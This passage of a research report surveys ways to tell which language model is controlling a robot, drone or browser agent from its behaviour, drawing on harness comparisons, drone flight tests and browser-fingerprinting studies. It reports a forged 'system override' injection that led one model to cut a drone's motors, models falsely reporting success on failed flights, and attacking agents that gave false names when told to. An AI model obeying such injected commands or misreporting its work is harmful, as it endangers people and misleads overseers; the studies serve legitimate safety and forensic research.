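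The real experiment may have a milder version of this problem, because Llama 4 was much weaker than the other models. The variance among the four completion rates on the wheeled robot is about 72 squared percentage points, but only about 14 without Llama 4. If the 0.74 were based on completion rates, and run-to-run variation stayed the same, removing Llama 4 would reduce it to about 0.36. The spread in out-of-policy rates depends less on Llama 4, since Gemini's rate is also far from the other two.

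Four models are a small sample. An operator's actual options might include several versions of one model and copies that another developer has trained to imitate it. These would probably be much harder to tell apart than four models from four companies.

### When the harness changes and the model doesn't

Cardenas and colleagues also kept GPT-5.2 in control of the wheeled robot and changed the software around it. They compared ROSClaw with ROSA, another framework that connects language models to robots. They tested each framework with and without the numerical speed limits in the model's prompt. The validator enforced the same limits throughout.

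| Framework | Model could see the limits? | Out-of-policy rate | Blocked requests per prompt | Median overspeed severity | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROSClaw | Yes | 9% | 0.18 | 1.22 | 84.0% |
| ROSClaw | No | 12% | 0.27 | 1.25 | 82.5% |
| ROSA | Yes | 14% | 0.34 | 1.29 | 75.5% |
| ROSA | No | 22% | 0.52 | 1.34 | 73.0% |

The out-of-policy rate rose from 9% to 22% with the same model. This 13-point rise is larger than the 5-point gap between GPT-5.2 and Claude in the main experiment, and it looks too large to be chance, although the smaller changes from row to row could be.

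The third row shows how a change of harness can make it hard to identify a model from its blocked requests. GPT-5.2 running in ROSA with visible limits and Claude running in ROSClaw both had an out-of-policy rate of 14%. They had 0.34 and 0.32 blocked requests per prompt, and severities of 1.29 and 1.28. An investigator who had enrolled Claude in ROSClaw, and didn't know that the harness had changed, could easily mistake GPT-5.2 for Claude. Their completion rates, 75.5% and 86.5%, would be a warning sign.

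Cardenas and colleagues suggest that ROSClaw's tool descriptions and error messages helped GPT-5.2 choose a permitted action after a refusal. GPT-5.2 was the only model they ran in both frameworks, so the experiment can't show whether ROSA would have changed the order of the four models.

Newer experiments have found even larger effects. *SO-101 Bench* (Hickok, 2026) tested GPT-6.1 Sol on the same 60 tasks with a simulated robot arm, using three harnesses. Sol succeeded on 35% of tasks when it commanded the arm through tool calls, 67% when it wrote code to do so, and 85% when it wrote code and also handed grasping to a vision-language-action model. In that last harness, four language models had success rates ranging from 55% to 85%. Changing the harness therefore shifted the success rate by up to 50 percentage points, compared with up to 30 for changing the model. However, the harnesses were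 very different, and one used a second model for grasping.

Harness changes affect some models more than others. Handing over the grasping raised Sol's success rate by about 18 points, Gemini 4 Argon's by 12, and that of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, a cheaper model, by 35. The models' ranking stayed the same, but the gap between Gemini and DeepSeek shrank from 35 points to 12. An investigator therefore couldn't correct for the harness by subtracting the same amount from every model's score.

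The form of a model's actions also affects its results. *Fewer Tokens, Better Action* (2026) compared tool calls with code for GPT-6 Astra, using the same basic robot skills. Writing code gave a 14% higher success rate and used 65% fewer tokens. Code can also combine many actions in a single request, so a fingerprint based on the order of tool calls might not work at all if the model switched to code.

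Removing one part of the prompt can greatly change how many actions a model proposes. In *Frontier LLMs Enter the World of Robotics*, GPT-6 Astra proposed an average of 16.7 actions per task with the full harness. Without the description of the gripper's shape and how to make contact with it, the average rose to 51.6. The comparison covered only ten tasks, each run once, but an operator who saw the number of requests triple might reasonably suspect a new model.

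An identification method for robots should therefore compare runs from the same version of the harness. Classifiers for browser agents also lose accuracy when the harness changes.

### Removing the effects of the task and harness

Another approach is to estimate how much the task and harness contribute to behaviour, then subtract it. Haokai Zhao, Gao and colleagues (2026) did this for software agents in *On the Behavioral Traits of LLM Agents*. They collected 345,667 traces of agents doing digital work such as writing code, browsing the web and answering customers. After filtering and sampling, they analysed 27,803 traces from 80 models and 50 harnesses.

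They computed 318 features for each trace. Of these, 211 described the agent's steps, such as how often it planned or how often analysis followed an action. The other 107 described its language, such as how often it wrote "we". For each feature, they then fitted

y = μ + task + harness + model + error

and subtracted the task and harness effects. The model term matters even though they didn't subtract it. If one model had produced most of a harness's traces, a calculation without this term would mistake that model's habits for an effect of the harness.

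A feature then had to pass three tests:

- *Stability.* They split each model's runs on a type of task into two random halves and compared the averages. The correlation, adjusted with the Spearman–Brown formula for the smaller halves, had to be at least 0.7. This left 179 features.
- *Consistency.* Models that scored high on one type of task had to score fairly high on others, with an average correlation of at least 0.3. This left 118.
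- *Discriminability.* At least 10% of the remaining variance had to be between models. This left 79.

Most of the original features were therefore poor evidence of the model's identity. The 79 that remain are also individually weak, with intraclass correlations from 0.10 to 0.49, well below ROSClaw's 0.74. This difference might be expected, since the software agents did very varied work while the robots repeated a small set of tasks. The share of steps spent on planning, for example, has an intraclass correlation of 0.24, so by the Spearman–Brown formula an investigator would need about 42 runs to measure it with a reliability of 0.93, compared with five in the ROSClaw example. Combining many features would reduce the number of runs needed.

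The method would need some changes for robots. Of the 79 features, 48 measure the agent's language, and a robot's harness may not save that text. The other 31 also depend on text, because a language model labelled each step by quoting from what the agent wrote. On a sample of 56 steps, those labels agreed only weakly with a human's (a kappa of 0.30, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect). Agreement was even lower for planning and reasoning, which most of the 31 features involve. A consistent labeller can still produce a useful fingerprint, but the fingerprint may reflect a model's phrasing more than its actions. With robots, an investigator could avoid this problem by counting tool calls directly.

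Three of the four ROSClaw models appear in this study. Haokai Zhao and colleagues scored how often models state and return to a plan, in standard deviations from the average. GPT-5.2 scored −1.62 and Claude Opus 4.6 scored −0.34. The out-of-policy rates couldn't reliably separate these two models. Gemini 3.1 Pro was close to Claude on planning, at −0.49, but much higher on a second scale for analysing observations before acting. If the same habits appear when these models control robots, counting sensor checks and changes of plan might distinguish them better than counting blocked requests.

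### Habits that depend on the task

A model can be distinctive in two ways. It might drive slowly whatever the instruction, or it might behave normally on most tasks and oddly on a few. Kriegmair and Wulff (2026), in *Machine individuality*, separated these in a study of text models. They asked ten open models to rate more than 100,000 words on 14 scales, such as how exciting or how masculine a word is. Each model rated each word five times, which produced 74.9 million ratings in total. They described each rating as

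yᵢⱼₖ = μ + τᵢ + βⱼ + ιᵢⱼ + εᵢⱼₖ

for word *i*, model *j* and repetition *k*. Here *τ* is what the models agree on about the word, *β* is a model's tendency to give high or low ratings in general, *ι* is its particular reaction to that word, and *ε* is random variation.

On average, the particular reactions (*ι*) accounted for 16.9% of the variance, ranging from 4.8% for how positive a word is to 34.0% for whether it seems masculine or feminine. Agreement between the models accounted for 32.1%, leaving about half for general tendencies and random variation. To check that the particular reactions weren't an artifact of the method, Kriegmair and Wulff simulated data without any. Their share was then below 0.033%.

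A model's reactions also formed a pattern across the scales. Its unusual ratings on 13 scales helped predict its unusual ratings on the fourteenth, 1.74 to 3.43 times as well as other models' ratings did.

The equivalent for a robot would be a model that drives normally but always turns the word "shake" into a rotation. Such a habit could help identify the model. An attacker could hide a general tendency to drive fast by adding "drive slowly" to the prompt, but copying a model's odd reactions to hundreds of instructions would be much harder. The consistency test of Haokai Zhao and colleagues would tend to discard such habits because they don't carry over between types of task. Discarding them makes sense in a search for general traits, but an investigator who can choose the robot's tasks might want to keep them.

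Rating words is very different from controlling a robot, and Kriegmair and Wulff leave open whether these reactions predict what a model does in practice. Their method could help answer that question. It requires several models to perform the same tasks several times each, as in the ROSClaw experiment. Applying it to the ROSClaw logs could separate a model's general caution from its reactions to particular instructions.

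### How quickly a fingerprint goes out of date

The four ROSClaw models were early-2026 versions, and Cardenas and colleagues present their results as an illustration of the method, not a lasting ranking. Newer models still differ when they control robots. *Frontier LLMs Enter the World of Robotics* tested four of them in the same harness. GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 scored almost the same at following instructions, at 0.96 and 0.97. When the researchers degraded the camera images, Sol's score fell to 0.18 and Opus's only to 0.76. Degrading the images might therefore be a very good way to distinguish these two models. But each model attempted each case only once, so the experiment doesn't show how much a model's score varies between runs.

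Two versions of one company's model can differ more than two companies' models do. On the planning scale, GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6 were 1.3 standard deviations apart. GPT-5.5 (0.71) scored 2.3 standard deviations above GPT-5.2, and Claude Opus 4.8 (1.68) scored 2.0 above Opus 4.6. An operator who collected reference traces from GPT-5.2 and then accepted an update would probably need to collect new ones before trusting any comparison.

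## How models differ when they fly drones

The largest comparison of language models flying drones is probably the DroneServer test by Ramos Silva and Burke. They tested 22 models, counting one twice because it flew both with and without reasoning, on 1,010 simulated flights and 27 real ones. Every model had the same 98 tools. The drones ran ArduPilot or PX4, the two leading open-source autopilots.

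Most of the simulated flights come from eleven core models made by OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI. Each attempted eight missions, five times on each autopilot. The other simulated models usually flew a mission only once, so their results don't show how consistently they behave.

Six of the eight missions were routine: hovering, flying to a point 60 metres away, flying a square, following an uploaded flight plan, returning to the launch point, and changing and then restoring an autopilot setting. The other two tested safety. One was an order to fly to a point 50 kilometres away, far outside the drone's geofence. The other was a forged "system override" telling the model to cut the motors, climb to 5,000 metres and erase the flight logs. The researchers scored flights from the aircraft's own records because the models' reports were often wrong.

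The table gives a judgment of how well each measure distinguishes the core models.

| Measure | Flights per core model | What it separates |
|---|---|---|
| Success across the eight missions | About 78 | The weakest models from the strongest |
| Length of a ten-second hover | 10 | Some individual models |
| Response to the distant destination | 10 | Probably two groups of models |
| Response to the forged override | 10 | One setting of one model |
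| Recovery after a failed request | About 13 on average | Weak models from strong ones |
| False reports of success | Only the flights that failed | Neither, on current evidence |

### Mission success

On ArduPilot, success rates ranged from 69% for Grok 4.20 with reasoning off to 100% for five models. Four of those five passed all 40 flights, which gives a 95% confidence interval of 91% to 100%. Grok's interval is 54% to 81%, so an investigator could distinguish it from the best models. Claude Haiku 4.5 passed 37 of 40, and its interval of 80% to 97% overlaps with that of the best models.

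The models ranked in a similar order on PX4 and ArduPilot (a rank correlation of 0.87, where 1 means the same order). But several models tied at 100% on each autopilot, so the correlation mostly shows that the same models led and trailed on both. GPT-5.2 dropped from 97% on ArduPilot to 83% on PX4. After switching autopilots, an operator could mistake a drop like that for a change of model.

The mission to upload a flight plan to PX4 and follow it separated the models much better than the overall score did. Three models succeeded in all five flights, and three failed in all five. Five flights are enough to tell a model in one group from a model in the other, but more flights with the same results would not distinguish two models in the same group. Some of the original failures came from defects in DroneServer, so the researchers fixed the software and flew the affected missions again.

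### How long a ten-second hover lasts

In the hovering mission, the model had to hold the drone steady for "about ten seconds". Only 26 of 110 simulated hovers lasted between eight and twelve seconds, while 53 were shorter and 31 were longer.

These totals combine models that behaved very differently. The median hover lasted 1.9 seconds for Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite and 18.1 seconds for Claude Opus 5. The autopilot made almost no difference in simulation, where the medians for ArduPilot and PX4 were 0.2 seconds apart.

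Hover time could help separate two models that both complete their missions, because it doesn't simply measure ability. Claude Opus 5 passed every scored flight on ArduPilot, yet it had the longest median hover of the eleven models.

Hover lengths differ because models can pass the time only by making more tool calls, and they don't always do so. In nine hovers, the model wrote that it would wait ten seconds but ended the hover in the same message, so no time passed. Other models checked the drone's position repeatedly, and their hovers lasted roughly the number of checks multiplied by the time each check took.

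Ten hovers per model are probably enough to distinguish the two extremes, but not neighbouring models. The eleven models' medians range from 1.9 to 18.1 seconds and are about 1.6 seconds apart on average. Typical decision times ranged from 0.6 to 3 seconds across models, so one extra check could move a hover past the next model's median.

The time per check also depends on the drone. On the real aircraft, reading the position took about 0.13 seconds with ArduPilot and 1.13 seconds with PX4. An investigator with the harness's log should probably count the checks and treat their duration separately.

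The prompt also greatly affects how long a drone hovers. Claude Haiku 4.5 made all nine of the hovering flights on real drones. On four of them, the prompt only asked for ten seconds, and the hovers lasted 2.6 to 5.1 seconds. On the other five, the prompt told the model to keep reading the drone's data until the time had passed, and the hovers lasted 8 to 41 seconds, even though four of those five prompts asked for only five seconds.

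### Refusing dangerous orders

Each of the eleven models was told in ten trials to fly 50 kilometres away. They declined in 48 of the 110 trials. In the other 62 they requested the flight, and the server blocked it each time.

The pooled figures would look much the same if every model declined a little under half the time or if five models nearly always declined and the other six nearly always tried. In the first case, a refusal would not help identify the model flying the drone, but in the second, the response to a single prompt would roughly halve the number of likely candidates.

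Ramos Silva and Burke observe that the same models declined, or tried and were blocked, on both autopilots. This suggests that the response depends on the model rather than the autopilot, which would help an investigator. However, the response would identify only a group of models, not a particular one.

Grok 4.20 with reasoning off cut the motors in all ten of its forged-override trials. A safeguard required it to repeat the request with a one-time code, which the server returned along with a description of the consequences. No other core model carried out a destructive command that the researchers counted as a failure.

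With reasoning on, the same Grok model refused all ten times. Changing this setting could therefore look like changing the model. An operator might want an alarm in either case, but the alarm alone would not prove that someone had installed a different model.

Older work shows that a prompt can easily remove such differences. In *Defining and Evaluating Physical Safety for Large Language Models*, Tang, Chen and Ho (2024) gave seven models more than 400 instructions for writing drone-control code and scored how well each model recognised and refused the dangerous ones. Google's Gemini Pro scored 25.0% and OpenAI's GPT-3.5-turbo 12.5%. Adding examples of safe responses to the prompt raised these scores to 87.5% and 87.2%.

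They also found that the models best at controlling a drone tended to be the least safe. That pattern may not have lasted, because in the DroneServer flights the model that cut the motors was also the worst at completing missions.

### Errors and false reports

Models often made a request that failed or that the server rejected. They still completed the routine mission in 46 of the 67 ArduPilot flights where this happened, compared with 39 of 74 on PX4. On ArduPilot, four models recovered every time and Grok 4.20 never did, with reasoning on or off.

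This measure mostly repeats the success rates. It records whether the model eventually finished, but not how it retried, which the logs would show.

False reports are even harder to use. The models told the operator that 62 of the 124 failed flights had succeeded. The strongest models fail too rarely for their rate of false reports to be meaningful. Grok 4.20 with reasoning off failed 29 of its 79 scored flights, and those 29 were nearly a quarter of all the failures in the study.

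Of the 62 false reports, 28 also began with a misleading message from the server, which the model repeated. The message was usually "success", sent when the autopilot had accepted a movement command but the drone hadn't yet moved. The other 34 false reports originated with the models. Rewording one server message could therefore change the rate of false reports even if the model stayed the same.

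Whether a model falsely reports success also depends on the kind of failure. In 20 failed flights, the model sent its next command without checking that the drone had arrived, and it reported success every time. No model claimed success in the 18 other failures, where the error was plainly visible. A fair comparison would require giving each model the same failure several times.

### Drone-Bench

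Anthropic's *Project Pilot* describes a different kind of test. Andon Labs, a company that evaluates AI agents, built a benchmark called Drone-Bench around the goal of finding and following a particular person in an office. It has five tasks:

- *Reconstruct*: turn videos of the office into a 3D model and a map of obstacles.
- *Localize*: work out where the drone is on the map from its camera view.
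- *Navigate*: plan a path between rooms and fly it, correcting for errors along the way.
- *Detect*: find the person in the drone's video, using a reference photo.
- *Follow*: keep the person in the centre of the picture and at a steady distance.

The model writes software for each task, and the software then runs in a simulator. In DroneServer, by contrast, the model requests each action during the flight. When a drone runs finished software, its behaviour may reflect the program more than the model that wrote it.

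Andon Labs first worked with coding agents to write a baseline solution to each task. A model completes a task if it does at least as well as the baseline. Its staff are AI experts but not full-time roboticists, so the baseline is a reasonable effort, not the best possible one. Anthropic's model came first, so it is reassuring that Anthropic had no access to the benchmark.

The 15 models ranged from GPT-4o to Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, and newer models generally got further on every task. By mid-2026 the best results had reached the baseline on four of the five tasks and about 47% of it on the fifth, Reconstruct. When Claude Fable 5 controlled a real drone, it followed a person more closely than Andon's software did, but it flew into a wall that its map showed as a doorway.

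Those results use each model's best run out of ten. On average, Fable 5 reached the baseline on only three tasks. Anthropic estimates that models' consistent performance is about six months behind their best performance.

A best-of-ten score is a poor way to tell models apart. A model that succeeds on 30% of runs has a 97% chance of succeeding at least once in ten, so it would usually get the same score as a model that succeeds every time. The average shows the difference, and the full set of ten results is better still.

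### Why success rates stop distinguishing models

A *ceiling effect* occurs when most models complete a task. If two models always succeed, a successful flight gives no evidence about which one is flying. Small differences in success rate are also hard to detect. An investigator would need more than 1,100 flights from each model to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference between success rates of 98% and 96%.

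The same problem occurs with small models. Two that ran on a laptop attempted eight DroneServer missions, and both passed the same two and failed the other six.

Stricter scoring can reveal differences between models that looser scoring misses. All 110 hovering flights passed under the original scoring, which checked altitude and landing but not how long the drone hovered. Under that scoring, eight of the eleven core models passed at least 90% of the routine missions on ArduPilot, and seven did on PX4. When Ramos Silva and Burke also scored the hover time, one model passed at least 90% on ArduPilot and three did on PX4.

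Harder tasks also help for a while, but the Drone-Bench trend suggests that they would need replacing often. A good identification test would measure differences between models that persist as the models improve.

### Features that might still differ

A successful flight contains much more information than its score. On ArduPilot, the core models made 14,769 tool calls in 440 flights, or about 34 per flight. Two models could both fly a perfect square but check the drone's position at different times or use different tools to move it.

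**Route.** Most of the DroneServer missions leave little choice of route. In the square mission, for example, the drone must fly north, east, south and then west. A longer mission required a back-and-forth survey with sixteen waypoints, but a model could choose which way the lines ran. However, each model's supervised survey appears only once in the results, and only nine of those flights received a score. An investigator can't tell from one survey whether a model would choose the same pattern again.

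In another mission, models had to find the nearest hospital with a map service and fly there at "a safe altitude". The core models flew this mission up to five times each, and 37 of the 51 scored flights succeeded. The altitudes and search terms they chose might show more about how the models differ than the success rate does.

**Order of checks.** A model might always read the battery level before takeoff, or confirm its position only after a long movement. These habits could persist as models become more capable, but they also depend on the prompt. Claude Haiku 4.5 added a health check before takeoff when told that it was controlling a real drone instead of a simulated one.

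**Response to ambiguity.** On the real drones, the researchers asked models to imagine rolling a die, use the result to choose a direction, move one metre that way and land. Models from five providers all did this on both the ArduPilot and PX4 drones, although the ten combinations of model and drone took twenty attempts. Success doesn't distinguish the models, but the direction they choose might. Claude Haiku 4.5 rolled a three and flew south on both drones. That could easily be a coincidence, and it would take many more rolls to show that the model tends to roll threes.

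**Unusual tools.** In four simulated hovers, the model waited by calling a tool that listens for status messages from the autopilot for up to ten seconds. Five of the six calls lasted almost exactly ten seconds. Four flights are too few to show that any model does this regularly, which would be a distinctive habit. Rarer oddities are even less useful. For example, only four of the 14,769 calls on ArduPilot named a tool that didn't exist.

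Ramos Silva and Burke have published the tool calls from their flights, so other researchers could test these ideas without running new flights. They could train a classifier on some of a core model's flights and check whether it recognises the rest. The test should use missions and prompts that were not in the training data, since five repeats of one mission may look alike for reasons that have little to do with the model.

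### Comparison with human pilots

Methods that identify a human pilot by the rhythm of their hand movements would probably not work on a model that sends high-level commands, because the model's flights produce far less data. Someone flying by hand moves the sticks continuously, and a recording could capture their reaction time, how smoothly they turn and how much they overcorrect in a gust. At 50 readings a second, a ten-minute flight would give 30,000 readings for each direction of stick movement. A DroneServer flight gives only a few dozen tool calls.

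The design of such a study would carry over better to language models. An investigator would have to record several pilots flying the same route on the same drone, then test whether the method still recognised them on another day or another aircraft. Otherwise the method might learn to recognise the drone instead of the pilot. A pilot's larger decisions, such as how they plan a search or how much battery they keep in reserve, also have close equivalents in a model's tool calls.

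A model's behaviour can change overnight, though, while a pilot's habits may change slowly with practice. One model can also control thousands of drones at once, so recognising it would not show who sent a particular drone.

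## Recognising a model from its ordinary actions

An operator may want to know which model is controlling a robot without interrupting the robot's work. The usual approach is to train a *classifier*, a program that learns from labelled examples how to sort new ones. Suppose a warehouse operator has enrolled three models, A, B and C, and wants to recognise each one from its everyday deliveries:

1. The operator runs every model on the same tasks, in the same harness, and labels each trace with the model's name.
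2. A program turns each trace into a feature vector, like the seven-number one in the earlier example.
3. The classifier learns which feature values go with which model.
4. The operator tests the classifier on new traces, preferably from new tasks. Otherwise the classifier may know only how each model drives to one particular loading bay.
5. The operator counts how often the classifier mistakes each model for each of the others.

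The result of the last step is a *confusion matrix*. Here is an invented one, with 20 test runs for each model:

| Model in control | Classifier named A | Classifier named B | Classifier named C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 18 | 2 | 0 |
| B | 1 | 16 | 3 |
| C | 1 | 12 | 7 |

The classifier was right in 41 of 60 runs (68%). It recognises A well but usually mistakes C for B.

### F1 and AUROC

*F1* is a score for one model that combines two questions. *Recall* is the share of the model's runs that the classifier recognised, which for B is 16 of 20, or 0.80. *Precision* is the share of runs labelled B that really came from B, which is 16 of 30, or 0.53. F1 is

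F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

This gives scores of 0.90 for A, 0.64 for B and 0.47 for C. *Macro-F1* is the plain average of the models' scores, here 0.67. Researchers often write these scores as percentages.

F1 suits closed-set identification. For the open-set task, researchers often use *AUROC*, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. The classifier scores each run by how unfamiliar it looks, and AUROC is the chance that a random run from an unenrolled model scores higher than a random run from an enrolled one.

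For example, suppose three runs of an unenrolled model D score 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3, and four runs of enrolled models score 0.7, 0.4, 0.2 and 0.1. D has the higher score in nine of the twelve possible pairs of a D run and an enrolled run, so the AUROC is 9/12, or 0.75. A perfect detector would get 1 and random guessing would get 0.5. An AUROC below 0.5 means that the unenrolled model looks more familiar than the enrolled ones.

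Even with an AUROC of 0.75, an operator who investigated every run that scored above 0.5 would catch only two of D's three runs and raise a false alarm on one of the four others.

### Fourteen models browsing the web

*Known By Their Actions*, the Oxford study of browser agents, is probably the most thorough test of this procedure on agents. The researchers tested whether a website could recognise the model behind a visitor. Fourteen models each attempted the same 1,050 tasks once. In 600 of the tasks they had to answer a question from Wikipedia, and in the other 450 they had to find a product on Amazon.

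All the models used the same harness, Midscene.js, which showed them screenshots of each page. A script in the page recorded clicks, scrolls, key presses and page changes, and the time of each. It had no access to anything the model wrote for itself. The researchers computed 41 features from each run, such as the average time between clicks, how far down the page the model scrolled, and how widely its clicks were scattered.

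They trained on half the tasks, used a quarter to tune the classifier, and tested on the remaining quarter. Of the five kinds of classifier they tried, *gradient-boosted trees* had the best average on every task set. A decision tree classifies an example through a series of yes-or-no tests on its features, such as whether the average gap between clicks exceeds four seconds. Boosting adds many small trees one at a time, each correcting the errors of the ones before it.

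| Task set | Website | Average F1, 14 models | Easiest model | Hardest model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2WikiMultiHop | Wikipedia | 79.4% | Seed-2.0-Lite, 96.1% | Qwen3.5-9B, 63.7% |
| FRAMES | Wikipedia | 75.3% | Qwen3.5-27B, 97.4% | Gemini 3 Flash, 52.7% |
| WebShop | Amazon | 74.2% | Seed-2.0-Lite, 93.4% | GLM-4.6V-Flash, 45.4% |
| DeepShop | Amazon | 72.6% | Qwen3.5-27B, 87.7% | Gemma-4-26B, 57.6% |

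Random guessing would be right about 7% of the time, so even the worst of these results is far above chance. The paper's headline figure of "up to 96%" matches the score of one model, Seed-2.0-Lite, on one task set, but the highest average in the table is 79.4%.

Average scores are higher when there are fewer candidate models. With two candidates, the average was 97% on 2WikiMultiHop and 96% on WebShop. These averages fell steadily as the researchers added models, reaching 78% and 74% with all 14 in that experiment. An operator can therefore identify a model much more reliably when choosing between two candidates than among a dozen.

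A model's ability had little to do with how recognisable it was. UI-TARS-1.5-7B, a small model trained to operate screens, answered fewer than 3% of the FRAMES test questions correctly but was identified with an F1 of 90%. Claude Opus 4.6 answered 88% correctly and was identified with an F1 of 69%. Across all 14 models, the correlation between ability and recognisability was only 0.14, which could easily be chance. This is encouraging for robots and drones, where success rates no longer distinguish models once most of them complete the task.

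The classifier also didn't need much training data. With about a third of the training traces, or 50 per model on the larger task sets, it came close to its best score. But it did need long runs. Averaged over the four task sets, macro-F1 was 27% after ten recorded events, 56% after 50 and 72% after 100, compared with 75% for complete runs.

### When the harness or task changes

The researchers repeated part of the experiment with six of the models in a second harness, Browser Use, which provides the page's text as well as screenshots. Random guessing among six models would be right about 17% of the time.

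| Trained on | 2WikiMultiHop, tested on Midscene.js | 2WikiMultiHop, tested on Browser Use | WebShop, tested on Midscene.js | WebShop, tested on Browser Use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Midscene.js | 81% | 10% | 83% | 16% |
| Browser Use | 10% | 80% | 21% | 81% |
| Both | 75% | 78% | 81% | 74% |

The classifier worked well when trained and tested on the same harness, but performed at roughly chance when tested on the other one. Training on both brought macro-F1 back to between 74% and 81%. The classifier may still have learned a separate set of fingerprints for each harness rather than habits common to both, in which case it would fail again on a third harness.

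The software around a model, its harness, can also be recognisable. Wang, Shafiq and Vekaria (2026), in *FP-Agent*, told seven browsing agents apart by how they typed, scrolled and moved the mouse, but these were whole products, each with its own harness. *Whose Agent Are You?* (2026) ran three open-source agents on the same model, GPT-5.4-mini, so that any differences would come from the harness. If a robot operator collected each model's reference samples in a different harness, the classifier could score very well by recognising only the harnesses.

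Changing the task also reduced accuracy in the Oxford study. A classifier trained on 2WikiMultiHop scored 41% on FRAMES, even though both consist of questions about Wikipedia, and one trained on FRAMES scored 50% on 2WikiMultiHop. Training on both raised the scores to 81% on 2WikiMultiHop and 77% on FRAMES. Classifiers trained on one of the two websites and tested on the other scored only 26% to 30%.

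The most extreme case was Qwen3.5-27B, whose F1 on FRAMES was 97.4% when the classifier had trained on other FRAMES questions but 1.9% when the classifier had trained on 2WikiMultiHop. The second score is well below chance, so something about this model's runs must have changed sharply between the two sets. The server may have run the model at different speeds on the two occasions, in which case part of the 97.4% would reflect the server rather than the model.

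### When the timing or prompt changes

Most of the evidence in the Oxford study came from timing. On 2WikiMultiHop, the most important features included how much the gaps between actions varied, the average time between clicks, and the time before the first action.

An agent's user could try to hide which model the agent uses by adding random delays. In the experiment, such delays sharply reduced the accuracy of a classifier trained on normal runs. Retraining the classifier on delayed runs restored most of its accuracy, because it relied more on actions, such as where the model clicked and how often it pressed keys like Enter or Backspace.

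A standard set of instructions had a similar effect. The researchers told four models on WebShop to follow a browsing procedure that included making one short search and checking the results in order. Macro-F1 fell from 92% to 44%, then rose to 96% after retraining on the new instructions.

These recoveries require labelled runs from the disguised model. A website owner could produce them by running the models with the same disguise. A robot operator whose model had been swapped by an attacker wouldn't know which disguise the attacker had chosen, but could add various delays and prompts to the enrolment runs in advance.

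Changing the serving software lowered the classifier's scores less than changing the harness did. With three open models, where chance is 33%, a classifier trained on runs from one serving program scored 83% to 84% on runs from another. It scored 70% to 73% when it used only the actions, without their timing. The researchers didn't vary the graphics processors or the location of the servers, and these could matter more.

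### Why an easily recognised model can be hard to flag

To test open-set identification, the researchers left out each of the 14 models in turn, trained the classifier on the other 13, and checked whether it could flag the missing one as unfamiliar. Most AUROCs were above 0.60, but they ranged from 0.38 for Seed-2.0-Lite on WebShop to 0.84 for GPT-5.4 on 2WikiMultiHop.

Seed-2.0-Lite was one of the easiest models to recognise when it was enrolled, but it scored below 0.5 on three of the four task sets when it wasn't. The two results are compatible.

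Suppose model A usually drives at 0.3 metres per second, B at 0.6 and D at 0.9. If the operator enrols all three, the classifier can easily separate D from B with a boundary at 0.75. If the operator enrols only A and B, the classifier needs only one boundary, at about 0.45. D's runs are all far above that boundary, so the classifier labels them B with high confidence. It would be less confident about an unusually slow run by B itself, at 0.46 metres per second. D would therefore look more familiar than an enrolled model, and the AUROC could fall below 0.5.

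The survey *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) reports that classifiers trained on a fixed list of categories often mistake an example from outside the list for one of the known categories. In *Uncertainty in Gradient Boosting via Ensembles*, Malinin, Prokhorenkova and Ustimenko (2020) explain that this affects boosted trees because their probabilities reflect how much the known categories overlap, not how far a new example is from all of them. The three researchers suggest training several classifiers and measuring how much they disagree, which worked well for detecting anomalous data in their experiments. An investigator could try the same with model fingerprints.

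In research on image recognition, Vaze, Han and colleagues (2021) found in *Open-Set Recognition* that classifiers that were more accurate on known categories were also better at spotting unknown ones, with a correlation of 0.95. This does not necessarily contradict the Oxford result, because Vaze and colleagues compared classifiers, whereas the Oxford researchers compared missing models under one type of classifier. A better classifier might help on average and still miss a model like Seed-2.0-Lite.

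### Identifying an attacker from its effects

*Say Shibboleth*, published in November 2026, tests identification with much less information, because the defender sees only an agent's effects on their own system.

The researchers built decoy services that appeared to hold passwords and other valuable material. To reach this material, an attacking agent had to complete steps that revealed something about itself, such as writing a justification for a change to the system. The defender only watched, but had designed what the agent would encounter, so the method falls between pure observation and giving the model set tasks.

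Fifteen models carried out the attacks. The researchers used three general-purpose harnesses and a fourth, Claude Code, which they paired only with Claude Opus 5. In the core experiments, each pairing of model and harness carried out six attacks, each with a task drawn at random from a set of seven. The tasks included collecting passwords and gaining access without being noticed.

The combined method identified the right model 90% to 92% of the time, but mainly because the agents gave their model names. Some decoys required a model name before opening a connection, and agents often supplied the true one. A rule that used only these declared names was right in 84% to 90% of runs.

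The researchers also tried to identify the models from behaviour alone. Their classifier compared short sequences of letters in the agent's writing with those in samples from each known model. Random guessing would be right about 7% of the time.

| Test | Decoy tool server | Decoy change desk |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks and harnesses both in training | 45% | 54% |
| Task left out of training | 36% | 54% |
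| Harness left out of training | 41% | 51% |

These scores are much lower than the headline figure but still well above chance. They ranged from 21% for GLM-5.3 to 81% for Grok-4.6. A new harness lowered them by only three or four percentage points, whereas it made the browser classifier useless. This is probably because a model's wording depends less on the harness than its clicks and timing do.

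Behaviour was a more reliable way to identify the models when the agents lied about their names. In a separate test with six models and one task, the researchers told the agents to give a false name, and the agents complied in 92% of runs. The accuracy of the declared names fell from 95% to 8%, while the accuracy of identification from behaviour fell only from 81% to 77%. The instruction covered only the name, but an attacker could also tell the model to write in another style.

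The researchers suggest trusting a declared name only if it belongs to an enrolled model, and otherwise identifying the model from its behaviour. This rule raised accuracy from 8% to 79%. But all the false names in the test belonged to models that weren't enrolled, and an attacker could defeat the rule by giving the name of one that was.

An easier test can produce a much higher score. The paper describes an earlier system, Trace, that used the commands an agent ran on a decoy to identify the agent's model family, and was correct in 98% of sessions. The test covered seven candidates and one scenario, and its sessions were of the same kind as the training sessions.

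The wording classifier would be of little use for most robots, because the model's commands, such as a request to drive at 0.5 metres per second, contain hardly any prose. It might work on a robot that talks to visitors or writes incident reports.

The method for identifying harnesses may transfer better. One decoy held a request open for 150 seconds to see when the harness timed out, and checked whether several requests arrived at once or one at a time. Together with a test of how the harness hid passwords from the model, these checks identified the correct harness out of four in 92% of runs. A robot operator could run similar checks first to avoid mistaking a new harness for a new model.

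### A proposed test on robots

This experiment is a proposal, and its numbers are illustrative. It would apply the same procedure to one type of robot, the small wheeled TurtleBot3 that Cardenas and colleagues used.

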